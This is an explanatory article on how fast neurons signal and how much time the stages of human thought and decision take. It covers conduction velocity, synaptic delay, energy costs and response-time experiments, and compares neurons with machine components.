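# Neural speed and the pace of human thought, compared with machines

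## Latency, throughput and the parts of a nerve signal

The speed of thought is the pace at which a mind takes in information, makes choices and gets things done. In people it depends on neurons, the cells that carry signals through the brain and body, which work on a scale of milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The transistors in a computer chip switch in fractions of a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), making them more than a million times faster. This ratio compares single components, so it doesn't show how much faster a machine could think than a person. How much thinking gets done in an hour also depends on how many components work at the same time and how often one needs another's output before it can continue.

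If every nerve signal in a person's body travelled twice as fast and nothing else changed, that person would not think twice as much in an hour, because signal travel takes up only part of the time that thinking takes. Two terms from engineering, latency and throughput, help explain how much smaller the gain would be and why there might be none for some kinds of work.

### Latency and throughput

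A production line has ten stations, each of which works on an item for one minute. Each item therefore takes ten minutes to finish. This is the line's latency, the time from the start of an operation to its result. Once the line is full, it finishes one item every minute. This is its throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. Someone who calculated throughput from the latency alone would expect six items an hour, but the line makes sixty because it works on ten items at once.

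Multiplying throughput by latency gives the number of items in progress. At one item per minute and ten minutes per item, the line holds ten items. Slow parts can therefore achieve high throughput by working at the same time. A single machine that did the entire job in one minute, one item at a time, would also make sixty an hour. The line matches it with stations a tenth as fast because ten of them are busy at once.

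Improving either latency or throughput can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. The usual classroom example is laundry. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017), a lecture on circuit design, describes a washer that takes 30 minutes and a dryer that takes 60. A student who finishes each load before starting the next gets one load every 90 minutes. A student who washes each load while the previous one dries gets one every 60 minutes, but each load now takes 120 minutes because it has to wait for the dryer. A second dryer removes the wait, so a load comes out every 30 minutes and each takes 90. Doubling the whole laundry brings the interval down to 15 minutes, but each load still takes 90 because the added machines are no faster.

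The slowest stage also limits the gain from overlapping. With a 30-minute washer, a 40-minute dryer and 20 minutes of folding, four loads take six hours one after another and three and a half hours overlapped, according to the University of Washington lecture slides *L10 Pipelining*. The gain is about 1.7-fold, rather than the threefold that three stages might suggest, partly because loads queue for the dryer and partly because machines stand idle while the first load works its way in and the last works its way out. Speeding up the wrong stage therefore achieves little. If one of the ten stations on the production line became twice as fast, the line would still deliver one item a minute, though each item would take nine and a half minutes of work instead of ten.

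### Parallel and serial work

Now suppose that each item has to be built from the finished item before it. An item cannot enter the line until the previous one has left, so nine of the ten stations are idle at any moment and output falls from sixty an hour to six. A second line would not help, because it would have nothing to start on. The only way to raise output is to shorten the ten minutes each item spends on the line.

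Work is parallel when its pieces can be done at the same time, and serial when each piece needs the result of the one before it. Parallel work can have high throughput even when latency is long, but latency sets the throughput of serial work.

The brain processes information both in parallel and serially. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, sends out about a million signals in parallel, each computed from its own part of the image. Adding up a long column of figures in one's head is serial, because every running total needs the one before it. People also do some tasks serially that could in principle be done in parallel. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although a player need not finish evaluating one move to evaluate another.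 Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the brain's input and its output would look less extreme if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. That would increase throughput a thousandfold without making any single thought faster.

### The path of a nerve signal

A neuron has branching extensions called dendrites, a cell body, and one long fibre called an axon. Signals from other neurons arrive at synapses, the junctions between cells. At most synapses the sending cell releases a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and starts a small electrical current in the receiving cell. A neuron can have thousands of synapses. Some currents push its voltage up and others hold it down, and the cell in effect adds them together.

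If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike (also called an action potential), a voltage pulse that lasts about a millisecond. A given neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the neuron passes information to the next cell through their timing and number.

The spike then travels along the axon, which can be less than a millimetre long or, between the spine and the foot, about a metre. Its speed is called the axon's conduction velocity. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with regular gaps. The spike in effect jumps from gap to gap, which is much faster than travelling along bare fibre. At the far end, the axon connects to other cells through synapses, and the sequence begins again.

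Thick, myelinated axons conduct fastest, but they take up room. Hari and Parkkonen (2015), in *The brain timewise*, describe the resulting compromise in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. A small fraction of thick axons keeps the shortest delays low, while a great many thin, slow ones provide most of the connections. Estimated delays across it range from 3 to 300 milliseconds, depending on the fibre. Hari and Parkkonen see the same compromise in computer chips, where thick, fast wires cover long distances and thin, slow ones make the dense local connections. In both cases, accepting longer delays on some connections makes room for more channels working in parallel.

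Each step from one neuron to the next includes crossing a synapse, building up to threshold and travelling along the axon. A higher conduction velocity shortens only the travel time. Suppose, for illustration, that travel takes 2 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond step. Doubling the conduction velocity cuts the step to 9 milliseconds, so a serial chain completes about 11% more steps in an hour. In general, if travel makes up a fraction *f* of the time, doubling the velocity gives a speed-up (old time divided by new time) of 1 / (1 − *f*/2), which reaches 2 only when *f* is 1.

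### Bits and entropy

Researchers measure the information that passes through a nerve, or through a person, in bits, a unit from the theory of communication. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and measured its information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Logarithms to base 2 give the measure in bits, a word Shannon credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

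A choice among eight equally likely options is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. The first question cuts the eight options to four, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. In symbols, log₂ 8 = 3. The number of questions grows slowly as options multiply, and twenty are enough to single out one thing among about a million.

If the odds are uneven, the answer is partly predictable and the average information is lower. Let one of the eight options have a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and 1/16, and let the last four have 1/64 each. The sensible way to guess is to ask about the favourite first. Half the time one question is enough, a quarter of the time it takes two, and only the four outsiders need six. The average comes to exactly 2 questions, or 2 bits, although there are still eight options. This average is the entropy of the choice:

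H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option *i* and the sum runs over all the options. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely and falls to zero when one of them is certain.

A teleprinter with 32 symbols can send at most 5 bits per symbol. English text carries less on average, because some letters are more common than others and neighbouring letters make each other more predictable. By Shannon's figures, E makes up about 12% of letters and W about 2%, so on frequency alone an E conveys about 3 bits and a W between 5 and 6. Zheng and Meister use a figure of about 1 bit per character for English prose.

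Applying this to behaviour is harder than applying it to a teleprinter, because someone has to decide what counts as a different action. A keystroke can come a millisecond earlier or land slightly harder, and with a fine enough measurement each variation would add entropy. Zheng and Meister specify a task and subtract any variation that doesn't affect it. For copying a text, they count which key is hit but not how hard. A rate in bits per second therefore always applies to a particular task, with its own set of options.

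### Four meanings of "speed of thought"

People use the phrase for at least four quantities, and each needs its own measurement.

| Meaning | Unit | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Metres per second | The distance between two points on a nerve and the delay between them |
| Response time | Milliseconds or seconds | The interval from the appearance of a stimulus to the person's response |
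| Information handled per second | Bits per second | The options in a task, their odds, the errors made and the time taken |
| Useful work finished per hour | Finished tasks per hour | The tasks that meet an agreed standard, and the elapsed time, waiting included |

Signal speed and response time both concern latency. Signal speed affects the delay along one stretch of nerve, while response time covers the whole delay between stimulus and response. The other two measures concern throughput. A change in one of the four doesn't necessarily change the others.

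Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain, at 100 million bits per second. They multiply three numbers: a million axons, about 50 spikes per second in each under strong stimulation, and about 2 bits per spike. The calculation doesn't include conduction velocity. If conduction velocity doubled, each spike would reach the brain a little sooner, but the same number would arrive per second.

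Response time is a poor guide to how much information a person handles per second. An advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute strikes ten keys a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. Yet when people in experiments press the key that matches whichever lamp lights up, each response takes several hundred milliseconds. The typist is faster partly because English is predictable, and typing slows sharply when the text is a string of random letters. The rest of the advantage must come from overlap, with the eyes reading later letters while the fingers type earlier ones. If each letter took 500 milliseconds to get from page to key, five would be in progress at any moment.

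Confusing these quantities can lead to bad predictions. Some promoters of brain–computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate neural activity directly, expect that more electrodes will let people express themselves vastly faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, objects that three things may grow at quite different rates: the signals a device can record, the brain states a decoder can tell apart, and what a person can choose, confirm and express. If Zheng and Meister are right that people process only about 10 bits per second across a wide range of tasks, an interface with more capacity would soon have little more information to transmit. Jiang's paper is an argument, not an experiment, and he leaves open whether a faster internal stream of plans or meanings exists behind the behaviour that researchers have measured.

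Useful work is the measure furthest removed from the nerve signal, and bits do not capture it. Shannon deliberately excluded meaning because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. A choice among eight equally likely options is 3 bits whether it concerns a sandwich or a surgical procedure, and a page of mistaken reasoning can contain as many bits as a correct proof. Work also includes time spent waiting, such as for a chemical reaction to finish or a colleague to reply. Measuring useful work per hour therefore requires a defined task, a standard for when it is done, and a time measurement that includes the waiting.

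## How fast neurons signal and what keeps them from going faster

A signal may take around ten milliseconds or less to pass from one neuron to a neighbouring one. Between distant parts of the brain, it can take tens of milliseconds, most of which it spends travelling along the axon.

### Conduction along the axon

An axon's conduction velocity depends mainly on its thickness and its myelin. According to Hari and Parkkonen, velocity rises in proportion to diameter in myelinated axons but only with the square root of diameter in unmyelinated ones. Doubling the diameter therefore doubles the velocity in a myelinated axon but raises it by only about 40% in an unmyelinated one.

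For myelinated axons, Innocenti (2017), in *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, gives the formula

V = (5.5 / g) × d

where V is the velocity in metres per second, d is the axon's inner diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and g is the ratio of the inner diameter to the outer one, myelin included. This ratio is usually about 0.7. Since d/g is simply the outer diameter, the formula amounts to 5.5 metres per second for each micrometre of total thickness.

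Most axons in the human brain are thin. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014) used an electron microscope to measure myelinated axons in white matter, the tissue beneath the cortex that consists largely of axons. The samples came from three human brains, at least two of them from donors in their seventies and eighties. Inner diameters ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres, but most sample averages were below 1. An axon of 0.6 micrometres, close to the average in many samples, conducts at about 4.7 metres per second according to Innocenti's formula.

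The true figure is probably a little higher, because standard preparation dries the tissue and shrinks it. In *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, Skoven, Andersson and colleagues (2025) found that the most common axon size in rats was 21% smaller with this preparation than with a freezing method that preserves the tissue better. If human axons shrink by the same proportion, the typical speed is about 6 metres per second.

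The delay along an axon is its length divided by its conduction velocity. The table shows the delay over 10 centimetres, roughly the distance between the front and the middle of the brain. Liewald and colleagues collected the animal speeds from earlier experiments.

| Conduction velocity | Delay over 10 cm | Where such a speed occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 333 ms | The slowest axons between areas of rabbit cortex |
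| 1 m/s | 100 ms | Roughly the upper limit for unmyelinated axons |
| 5 m/s | 20 ms | A typical myelinated axon in human white matter, by the formula |
| 27 m/s | 3.7 ms | The fastest axons in monkey cortex |
| 50 m/s | 2 ms | A 10-micrometre axon in a cat's peripheral nerve |

The first increases in speed save the most time. Going from 1 to 5 metres per second cuts the delay by 80 milliseconds, while going from 27 to 50 cuts it by less than 2.

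### From the synapse to the next spike

At the end of the axon, the spike opens channels that let calcium into the cell. The calcium makes small packets of chemical transmitter merge with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap between the two cells. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, which open and let current flow. This takes about half a millisecond to a millisecond. Release takes most of that time, since the gap is only about 20 millionths of a millimetre wide. Release is also unreliable. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) assumes, in calculating the brain's energy use, that a spike fails to release transmitter at half of the synapses it reaches.

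The receiving cell usually adds a longer delay. Its membrane stores electric charge, so an incoming current raises the voltage gradually. With a steady current, the rise follows

V(t) = V∞ (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where V(t) is the rise above the resting voltage after time t, V∞ is the rise that the current would eventually produce, and τ is the membrane's time constant, which is commonly 10 to 20 milliseconds in the main excitatory cells of the cortex. If the cell fires when its voltage has risen by θ, the time it takes to get there is

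t = τ ln[V∞ / (V∞ − θ)]

If a neuron has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, a current that would eventually raise its voltage by 30 millivolts brings it to threshold in about 7 milliseconds. A current five times as strong takes about 1 millisecond, and one that would eventually raise the voltage by only 16 millivolts takes 28. If the current would raise the voltage by less than 15 millivolts, the neuron never fires.

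How long a neuron takes to fire depends on how much input arrives at about the same time. Levy and Calvert estimate in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* that a cortical neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire. If they arrive too far apart in time, the charge from the early ones leaks away before the late ones can add to it.

These figures give a rough idea of how much time faster axons would save. Suppose a signal travels 10 centimetres at 5 metres per second, then spends 1 millisecond at the synapse and 7 in the receiving cell. The step takes 28 milliseconds. Doubling the conduction velocity cuts it to 18, making the step about 1.6 times as fast. If the receiving cell is only one millimetre away, at the end of a thin axon that conducts at 0.3 metres per second, the step takes about 11.3 milliseconds with the same delays at the synapse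 and in the cell. Doubling the velocity cuts that to 9.7, which is only about 1.2 times as fast, because the signal spends less of the total time in the axon over such a short distance.

### Maximum and average firing rates

After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for about one or two milliseconds, because the channels that produced the spike take time to reset. For a few milliseconds more, the neuron fires only if its input is stronger than usual. This refractory period limits the firing rate. If spikes must be at least 2 milliseconds apart, a neuron can fire at most 500 times a second, far less often than a transistor can switch.

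Cortical neurons rarely come close to this limit. Lennie cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons involved in a task fired up to 100 times a second, at least briefly. He calculated from the cortex's energy supply and the energy each spike uses that human cortical neurons can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds. When he chose values that all lowered the energy used per spike, the figure rose to 0.94.

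A neuron that fires once every six seconds on average can still fire within milliseconds of a strong input. But the low average rate limits throughput, because it means only a small share of neurons can be highly active at once.

### Speeds measured in the human brain

The best evidence on signal speed within the living human brain comes from patients who have electrodes on the brain's surface for medical reasons. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, analysed recordings from 74 people aged 4 to 51 (median 17) who were being assessed for epilepsy surgery.

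The doctors sent a one-millisecond electrical pulse through two neighbouring electrodes and recorded the response at the others. They did this ten times for each pair, five seconds apart. The researchers averaged the ten recordings and looked for the N1, the first negative swing in voltage between 9 and 100 milliseconds after the pulse. They could not look earlier because the pulse disturbs the recording. They matched the electrodes to an atlas of the brain's fibre tracts, estimated each tract's length from the patient's scans, and divided that length by the time to the N1 peak to estimate the signal's speed.

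Signals travelled much faster in adults than in children. After a pulse to the parietal lobe, towards the back of the head, the response in the frontal lobe peaked at about 45 milliseconds in three children aged 4, 7 and 8, and at 25 to 30 milliseconds in three adults aged 26, 34 and 35. Across the long tracts in the study, estimated speeds rose from about 1.5–3 metres per second in childhood to 3–6 in adulthood. The delay shrank by about 0.73 milliseconds a year before the age of 10 and by 0.43 milliseconds a year between 20 and 30. It reached its minimum, around 25 milliseconds, after the age of 30.

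Short fibres between neighbouring folds of the cortex also became about twice as fast, but reached only 2–3 metres per second. In adults, responses over both short and long connections typically peaked after 20 to 30 milliseconds, so the higher speed of the long tracts roughly made up for their length. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that short fibres are thinner and less myelinated than long ones, which fits their lower speed.

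All the patients had epilepsy, which might have affected the results, although van Blooijs and colleagues found no consistent difference between responses inside and outside the areas where seizures began. Their study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up. White matter can also change with learning, so age may not be the only influence on speed. An earlier stimulation study by Lemaréchal's group found that delays were only one millisecond shorter in people over 15 than in younger people, but that group used a model to separate axonal from synaptic delays, so the two studies did not measure quite the same thing.

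The N1 probably arises when synapses excite many receiving cells at about the same time. The time to its peak therefore includes the time for the pulse to trigger spikes, for the spikes to travel along the axons, for transmitter to cross the synapses and for current to build up in the receiving cells. Signals in slower axons arrive later and can delay the peak further. Dividing the length of the tract by the time to the peak thus underestimates how fast the axons conduct.

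Estimates of signal speed along the same connection depend on which part of the response is timed. In rats, Skoven and colleagues used light to make neurons fire in the motor cortex on one side of the brain and recorded the response on the other side, about 11.5 millimetres away along the fibres. The first clear response peaked after 5.6 milliseconds. A later negative wave, the N1, began at 7.2 milliseconds and peaked at 11.8. The first peak implies a speed of about 2 metres per second, and the N1 peak implies about 1.

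Another way to deal with the extra time is to compare connections of different lengths. Any delay that is the same for all of them then drops out. Nakae, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, recorded from 14 anaesthetised patients during surgery for brain tumours or epilepsy. They stimulated a region of the frontal lobe involved in language and plotted the time at which each response began against its straight-line distance from the stimulus. The best-fitting line was

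delay in milliseconds = 0.076 × distance in millimetres + 8.2

Each extra millimetre added 0.076 milliseconds of delay, a speed of 13.2 metres per second. Another 8.2 milliseconds did not depend on distance, so the line predicts a total delay of 15.8 milliseconds at 100 millimetres. Dividing that distance by the total delay would give only 6.3 metres per second, close to the top of van Blooijs and colleagues' adult range. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies could therefore come from how they calculated speed.

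The 13.2 figure is very uncertain, though. Distance explained less than 5% of the variation in delay (R² = 0.047), and Nakae and colleagues found no significant relationship when they analysed the three parts of the stimulated region separately. They also measured distance in a straight line. Real fibres curve, so the signals travelled further than measured, which makes the speed estimate too low. However, errors in measured distance tend to flatten the fitted line of delay against distance, which raises the estimate.

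The extra time also complicates the comparison between children and adults. If 10 milliseconds of the N1 delay were unrelated to travel and stayed the same throughout life, a fall in the total from 45 to 25 milliseconds would mean that travel time fell from 35 to 15 and the axons became 2.3 times as fast. If synapses and receiving cells also became faster with age, the axons would have sped up less. The twofold rise in speed is therefore better established for the whole connection than for the axons alone.

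### The space that fast axons take up

A myelinated axon's signal speed is proportional to its diameter, while its volume grows with the square of its diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes four times the volume for the same length, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times.

White matter makes up more than 40% of the volume of the human neocortex, according to Liewald and colleagues. As a rough illustration, suppose that it made up exactly 40%, that it consisted entirely of myelinated axons, and that all of them became twice as thick. The total volume would grow to 2.2 times its original size. Distances would be about 1.3 times as long, so travel times would fall by a factor of only about 1.5. The axons would also have to be longer, taking up still more room. Hari and Parkkonen point out that a large brain with only thick axons would be too big for birth.

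Large brains instead mix a few very thick axons with many thin ones, as in the corpus callosum. The shortest crossing times there stay below 5 milliseconds in all mammals because the thickest fibres are thicker in larger brains. Liewald and colleagues calculate that a 15-centimetre fibre would need to conduct at 30 metres per second to cross in that time. They found a 9-micrometre axon, which would be thick enough, but only by searching for the largest fibres. The thickest in their random samples measured about 5 micrometres.

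Most axons have similar diameters in large and small brains, so the typical signal delay grows with brain size. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, a study of callosal axons in mice, suggests that longer delays may have favoured brains in which each hemisphere specialises in different functions and depends less on the other.

A few fast fibres may be enough for a simple reaction. Innocenti describes a test that the psychologist Albert Poffenberger devised in the early twentieth century. A person responds with one hand to a stimulus that appears on the left or the right. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. If the stimulus and the hand are on opposite sides, information has to cross between the hemispheres before the person can respond.

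Crossing between the hemispheres adds only 3 to 5 milliseconds to the response. Yet Innocenti gives calculated delays of about 10 milliseconds for connections between the prefrontal and motor areas of the two hemispheres, and 12 to 13 milliseconds for connections between parietal areas. The difference may arise because the fastest axons trigger the response before most of the others have delivered their signals. Experiments with magnetic pulses applied through the skull also suggest that some fibres are fast. Skoven and colleagues cite human crossing times of 5 to 13 milliseconds over a path of 11 to 12 centimetres, or roughly 9 to 24 metres per second. They suspect that the pulses mainly activate large neurons.

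Slow axons may also have advantages. Liewald and colleagues suggest that a wide range of delays could help the brain recognise patterns in time, such as those that distinguish the sounds "b" and "p". If a slow axon carries an early part of a sound and a fast one carries a later part, both can reach the same neuron at the same time. Hari and Parkkonen suggest that varied delays also stop too many neurons from firing at the same time and strengthening the same connections. Both ideas are speculative, whereas the extra space that thicker axons need follows directly from geometry.

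### The energy that spikes cost

Spikes take a lot of energy because they let charged particles flow across the cell membrane, and the neuron has to pump them back. Transmitter causes a similar flow in receiving cells, which must also pump the particles back. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of a cell's work, powers this pumping.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) analysed energy use in rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of transmitter on receiving cells, 13% to maintaining the resting voltage, and 3% to recycling transmitter.

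Lennie adapted this energy budget to human neurons, which are larger and have more synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of this energy goes to the currents the spike triggers in receiving cells, and a third goes to conduction along the axon.

If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the entire brain normally uses, and at 13 per second it would need more than the entire body uses. Lennie treated 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy supply allows only one cortical neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any one time, even if all the others are silent. For visual cortex under strong stimulation, he put the share between one in 63 and one in 25, with one in 63 more likely.

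This calculation assumes that the brain's total energy use stays nearly constant. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports a supporting analysis by the neuroscientist Jamadar's laboratory. From measurements of glucose use and blood flow, the researchers found that a brain performing a task uses only about 5% more energy than one at rest.

Later work also found that sending signals uses much of the energy. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used to combine inputs within a neuron from the energy used to send signals elsewhere. The preprint gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The exact ratio is less certain than the title suggests. An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy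 and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. The result also depends on which processes count as computation.

Energy probably limits firing rates more than it limits conduction velocity. Thick, heavily myelinated axons take more energy to maintain, even when idle, but thin unmyelinated axons also use a lot of energy when they signal, because their bare membranes store more charge. Adding myelin can therefore save both energy and time, and the main obstacle to making every axon fast is lack of space.

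The brain's energy supply limits small increases in firing rate less than large ones. Lennie attributes about 13% of the cortex's energy use to restoring the ion balance after spikes. Doubling the average firing rate would raise the cortex's energy use by roughly 13%, and the whole body's by about 1%. Raising the average to 100 spikes per second, which individual neurons can reach for short periods, would make the cortex's energy use 79 times as high.

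## Where the time in a simple decision goes

A person who presses one key for a red light and another for a white one takes around half a second to respond, far longer than a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. In that time, the eye has to turn light into nerve signals, the brain has to identify the colour and choose a key, and a command has to reach the muscles of the hand. A clock measures only the total, and researchers have spent more than 150 years looking for ways to divide it into these stages.

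### Subtracting one task from another

Scientists first used response times to measure the speed of nerve signals. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, estimated this speed in humans by assuming that a response consists of separate steps, as Weindel, van Maanen and Borst (2024) recount in *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series*. If people respond later to a touch on the foot than to a touch on the hip, and nothing else differs, the delay is the time the signal takes to travel the extra length of nerve. The Swiss astronomer Adolph Hirsch put the speed in sensory nerves at about 34 metres per second, so an extra metre would add about 29 milliseconds.

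The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same reasoning to mental work. He planned to insert "some new components of mental action" and see how much longer the response took (quoted in Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015, *Donders is dead*). In one experiment, a person signalled with the right hand when they saw red light and with the left when they saw white. Telling the colours apart and choosing a hand added 154 milliseconds to the time for simply responding to a light, according to *Physiology and Pathology of the Brain and Nervous System*, an early account of the work. In another experiment, people repeated a vowel as soon as they heard it. Not knowing which of two vowels they would hear added only 56 milliseconds.

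Both tasks involve a choice between two options, yet one choice took nearly three times as long. People have repeated sounds since childhood, whereas "right hand for red" is an arbitrary rule. Subtraction therefore cannot give a single duration for choosing. The method also works only if adding a step leaves the others unchanged. People can prepare the movement in advance only if they already know which hand to use, so part of the 154 milliseconds may be movement time.

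### Changing the amount of work

The psychologist Saul Sternberg got around this problem by keeping the task the same and varying only the amount of one kind of work it required. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), he showed eight students a series of one to six digits and, after a short pause, a test digit. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong one on only 1.3% of trials.

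Response times rose in a nearly perfect straight line:

response time in milliseconds = 397 + 38 × number of digits in memory

A series of one digit thus took about 435 milliseconds and a series of six about 625. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that does not depend on the length of the series, such as seeing the test digit and moving the hand. Each comparison in memory adds the other 38. At that rate, a person checks about 26 digits a second, roughly four times as many as they could silently name. *Effect of a simple experimental control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2023) cites a later summary by Sternberg that gives a range of 35 to 45 milliseconds per item.

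The line for "yes" answers was about as steep as the line for "no" answers. If people stopped at the matching digit, they would check only about half the series on average, and the line for "yes" would rise half as fast. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole series even after they have found a match. He suggested that stopping after each comparison to check for a match might take longer than finishing the series. Practice made little difference. In a second experiment, six students answered from the same set of digits for an average of 120 trials before each measured response, and each digit still added 38 milliseconds.

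It is less certain that the comparisons run one at a time. Sternberg could rule out parallel comparisons that all start and finish together, because the length of the series would then not matter. He could also rule out parallel comparisons that take varying times but do not affect one another, because waiting for the slowest would add less time than he observed. But comparisons might run in parallel and share a limited capacity. Suppose the brain completes 26 comparisons a second on average, however many are in progress. The first then finishes after about 38 milliseconds, the next after another 38, and so on, which gives the same straight line as comparisons made one at a time. In that case, 38 milliseconds is the average time between completions, and a single comparison could take much longer.

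Varying the work also helps to identify stages in other tasks. *Timing the Brain* describes a task in which people judge whether a digit is above or below five. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene divided the task into reading the digit, comparing it with five, choosing a response and checking for errors. Spelling the digit out as a word changes how long reading takes. A digit close to five, such as six, takes longer to compare than a distant one, such as nine. Using the other hand changes the time to respond. Dehaene found that these effects added up. If spelling added 40 milliseconds and closeness added 30, a spelled-out digit close to five would take 70 milliseconds longer, as one would expect if each stage finished before the next began.

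Such a result supports a division into stages but does not prove it. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) describes a similar pattern in a colour-naming experiment as consistent with two successive stages. Weindel and colleagues argue that response times alone often cannot decide between explanations. Their method uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. It searches each trial for a sequence of brief patterns that recur across trials, and so estimates when each step occurred. This avoids averaging trials in which the same step came at different times, but the method still assumes that the steps occur one after another in a fixed order.

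### More options take longer

Response time also grows with the number of options, although each new option adds less than the one before. This regularity is Hick's law, after the British psychologist William Edmund Hick. In the form that Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, give, with one letter changed, it is

RT = c + b log₂(n + 1)

where RT is the response time, n is the number of equally likely options, c is the time that does not depend on the options, and b is the extra time per bit. The usual explanation for the added 1 is that a person also has to decide whether a signal has appeared at all. If c were 200 milliseconds and b were 150, a response would take 350 milliseconds with one option, 500 with three and 650 with seven. When the odds are uneven, response time depends on the entropy, so people respond faster on average if one option is much more likely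 than the others.

The time per bit depends heavily on the task. Going from two options to five adds exactly one bit by this formula, because n + 1 doubles from three to six. Donders ran his vowel tasks with both two and five options. The extra options raised his average times by 30 milliseconds when people repeated vowels they heard, but by only 4 when they named letters they saw. The shortest times rose by 5 milliseconds for repeating and 39 for naming, so the data are too rough to show which task takes less time per bit. All four increases are still far below the 150 milliseconds in the illustration. Evidently, a practised link between a signal and its response lets people choose among more options in little extra time.

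### How fast the brain sorts pictures

Recognition is quicker than the total response time might suggest. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed participants photographs they had not seen before, for 20 milliseconds each, and asked them to respond only if a photograph contained an animal. EEG signals from the front of the head began to differ between trials with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. People were right 94% of the time on average, according to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*.

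The EEG difference might partly reflect physical differences between the photographs. Pictures with animals may differ from others in colour or texture, and *The power of the feed-forward sweep* points out that averaging hundreds of trials would make such differences visible in the signal.

Response times offer a separate check. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that in later versions of the task, correct hand responses began to outnumber incorrect ones at about 260 milliseconds. That time includes movement. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026), which simulates human players, uses a standard estimate of about 70 milliseconds for the motor stage. That would leave at most 190 milliseconds for seeing the picture and deciding. When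 people answered by moving their eyes towards the picture with the animal, the same measure fell to 120 milliseconds, including movement. So 150 milliseconds is a reasonable figure for this kind of recognition but not a strict minimum.

Training did not reduce the time people needed to categorize photographs. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues had people practise with one set of photographs for three weeks. The participants then sorted new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. Fabre-Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the visual system needs a certain number of stages for this task and cannot compress them.

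### The 100-step argument

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the speed of such responses to argue that the brain must do most of its work in parallel. *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, a later paper, states the argument simply. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds per step. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows only 100 steps in sequence. Conventional AI programs of the time took far more, so the brain could not be running anything like them one instruction at a time.

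One of two objections in philosophy notes from the University of Hong Kong is that the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Printing a document is one step for a person who clicks a button but a great many for the computer. Similarly, a cortical neuron adds up its inputs in one step, but a computer that added them one by one would need thousands of instructions. A hundred neural steps can therefore involve far more work than a hundred computer instructions.

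The other objection, that conventional programs need not be serial either, is true but does little to weaken Feldman and Ballard's main point. A program that met the time limit by running many operations at once would have the parallel organisation that they thought the brain must have.

One hundred steps in half a second is probably too many for a chain of cortical neurons. A step to a neuron a millimetre away can take about 11 milliseconds and a step over 10 centimetres about 28, so half a second would allow about 44 short steps or 18 long ones. Only about 13 of the short steps would fit into the 150 milliseconds of picture sorting. Counting steps is also a simplification, because neurons do not fire in time with a common clock. Treves and Rolls (1997) asked whether feedback among neighbouring neurons could influence a response within about 20 milliseconds, and criticised earlier work for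 dividing time into artificial cycles. In a real circuit, the first neurons to fire can already affect their neighbours while the rest are still receiving their input.

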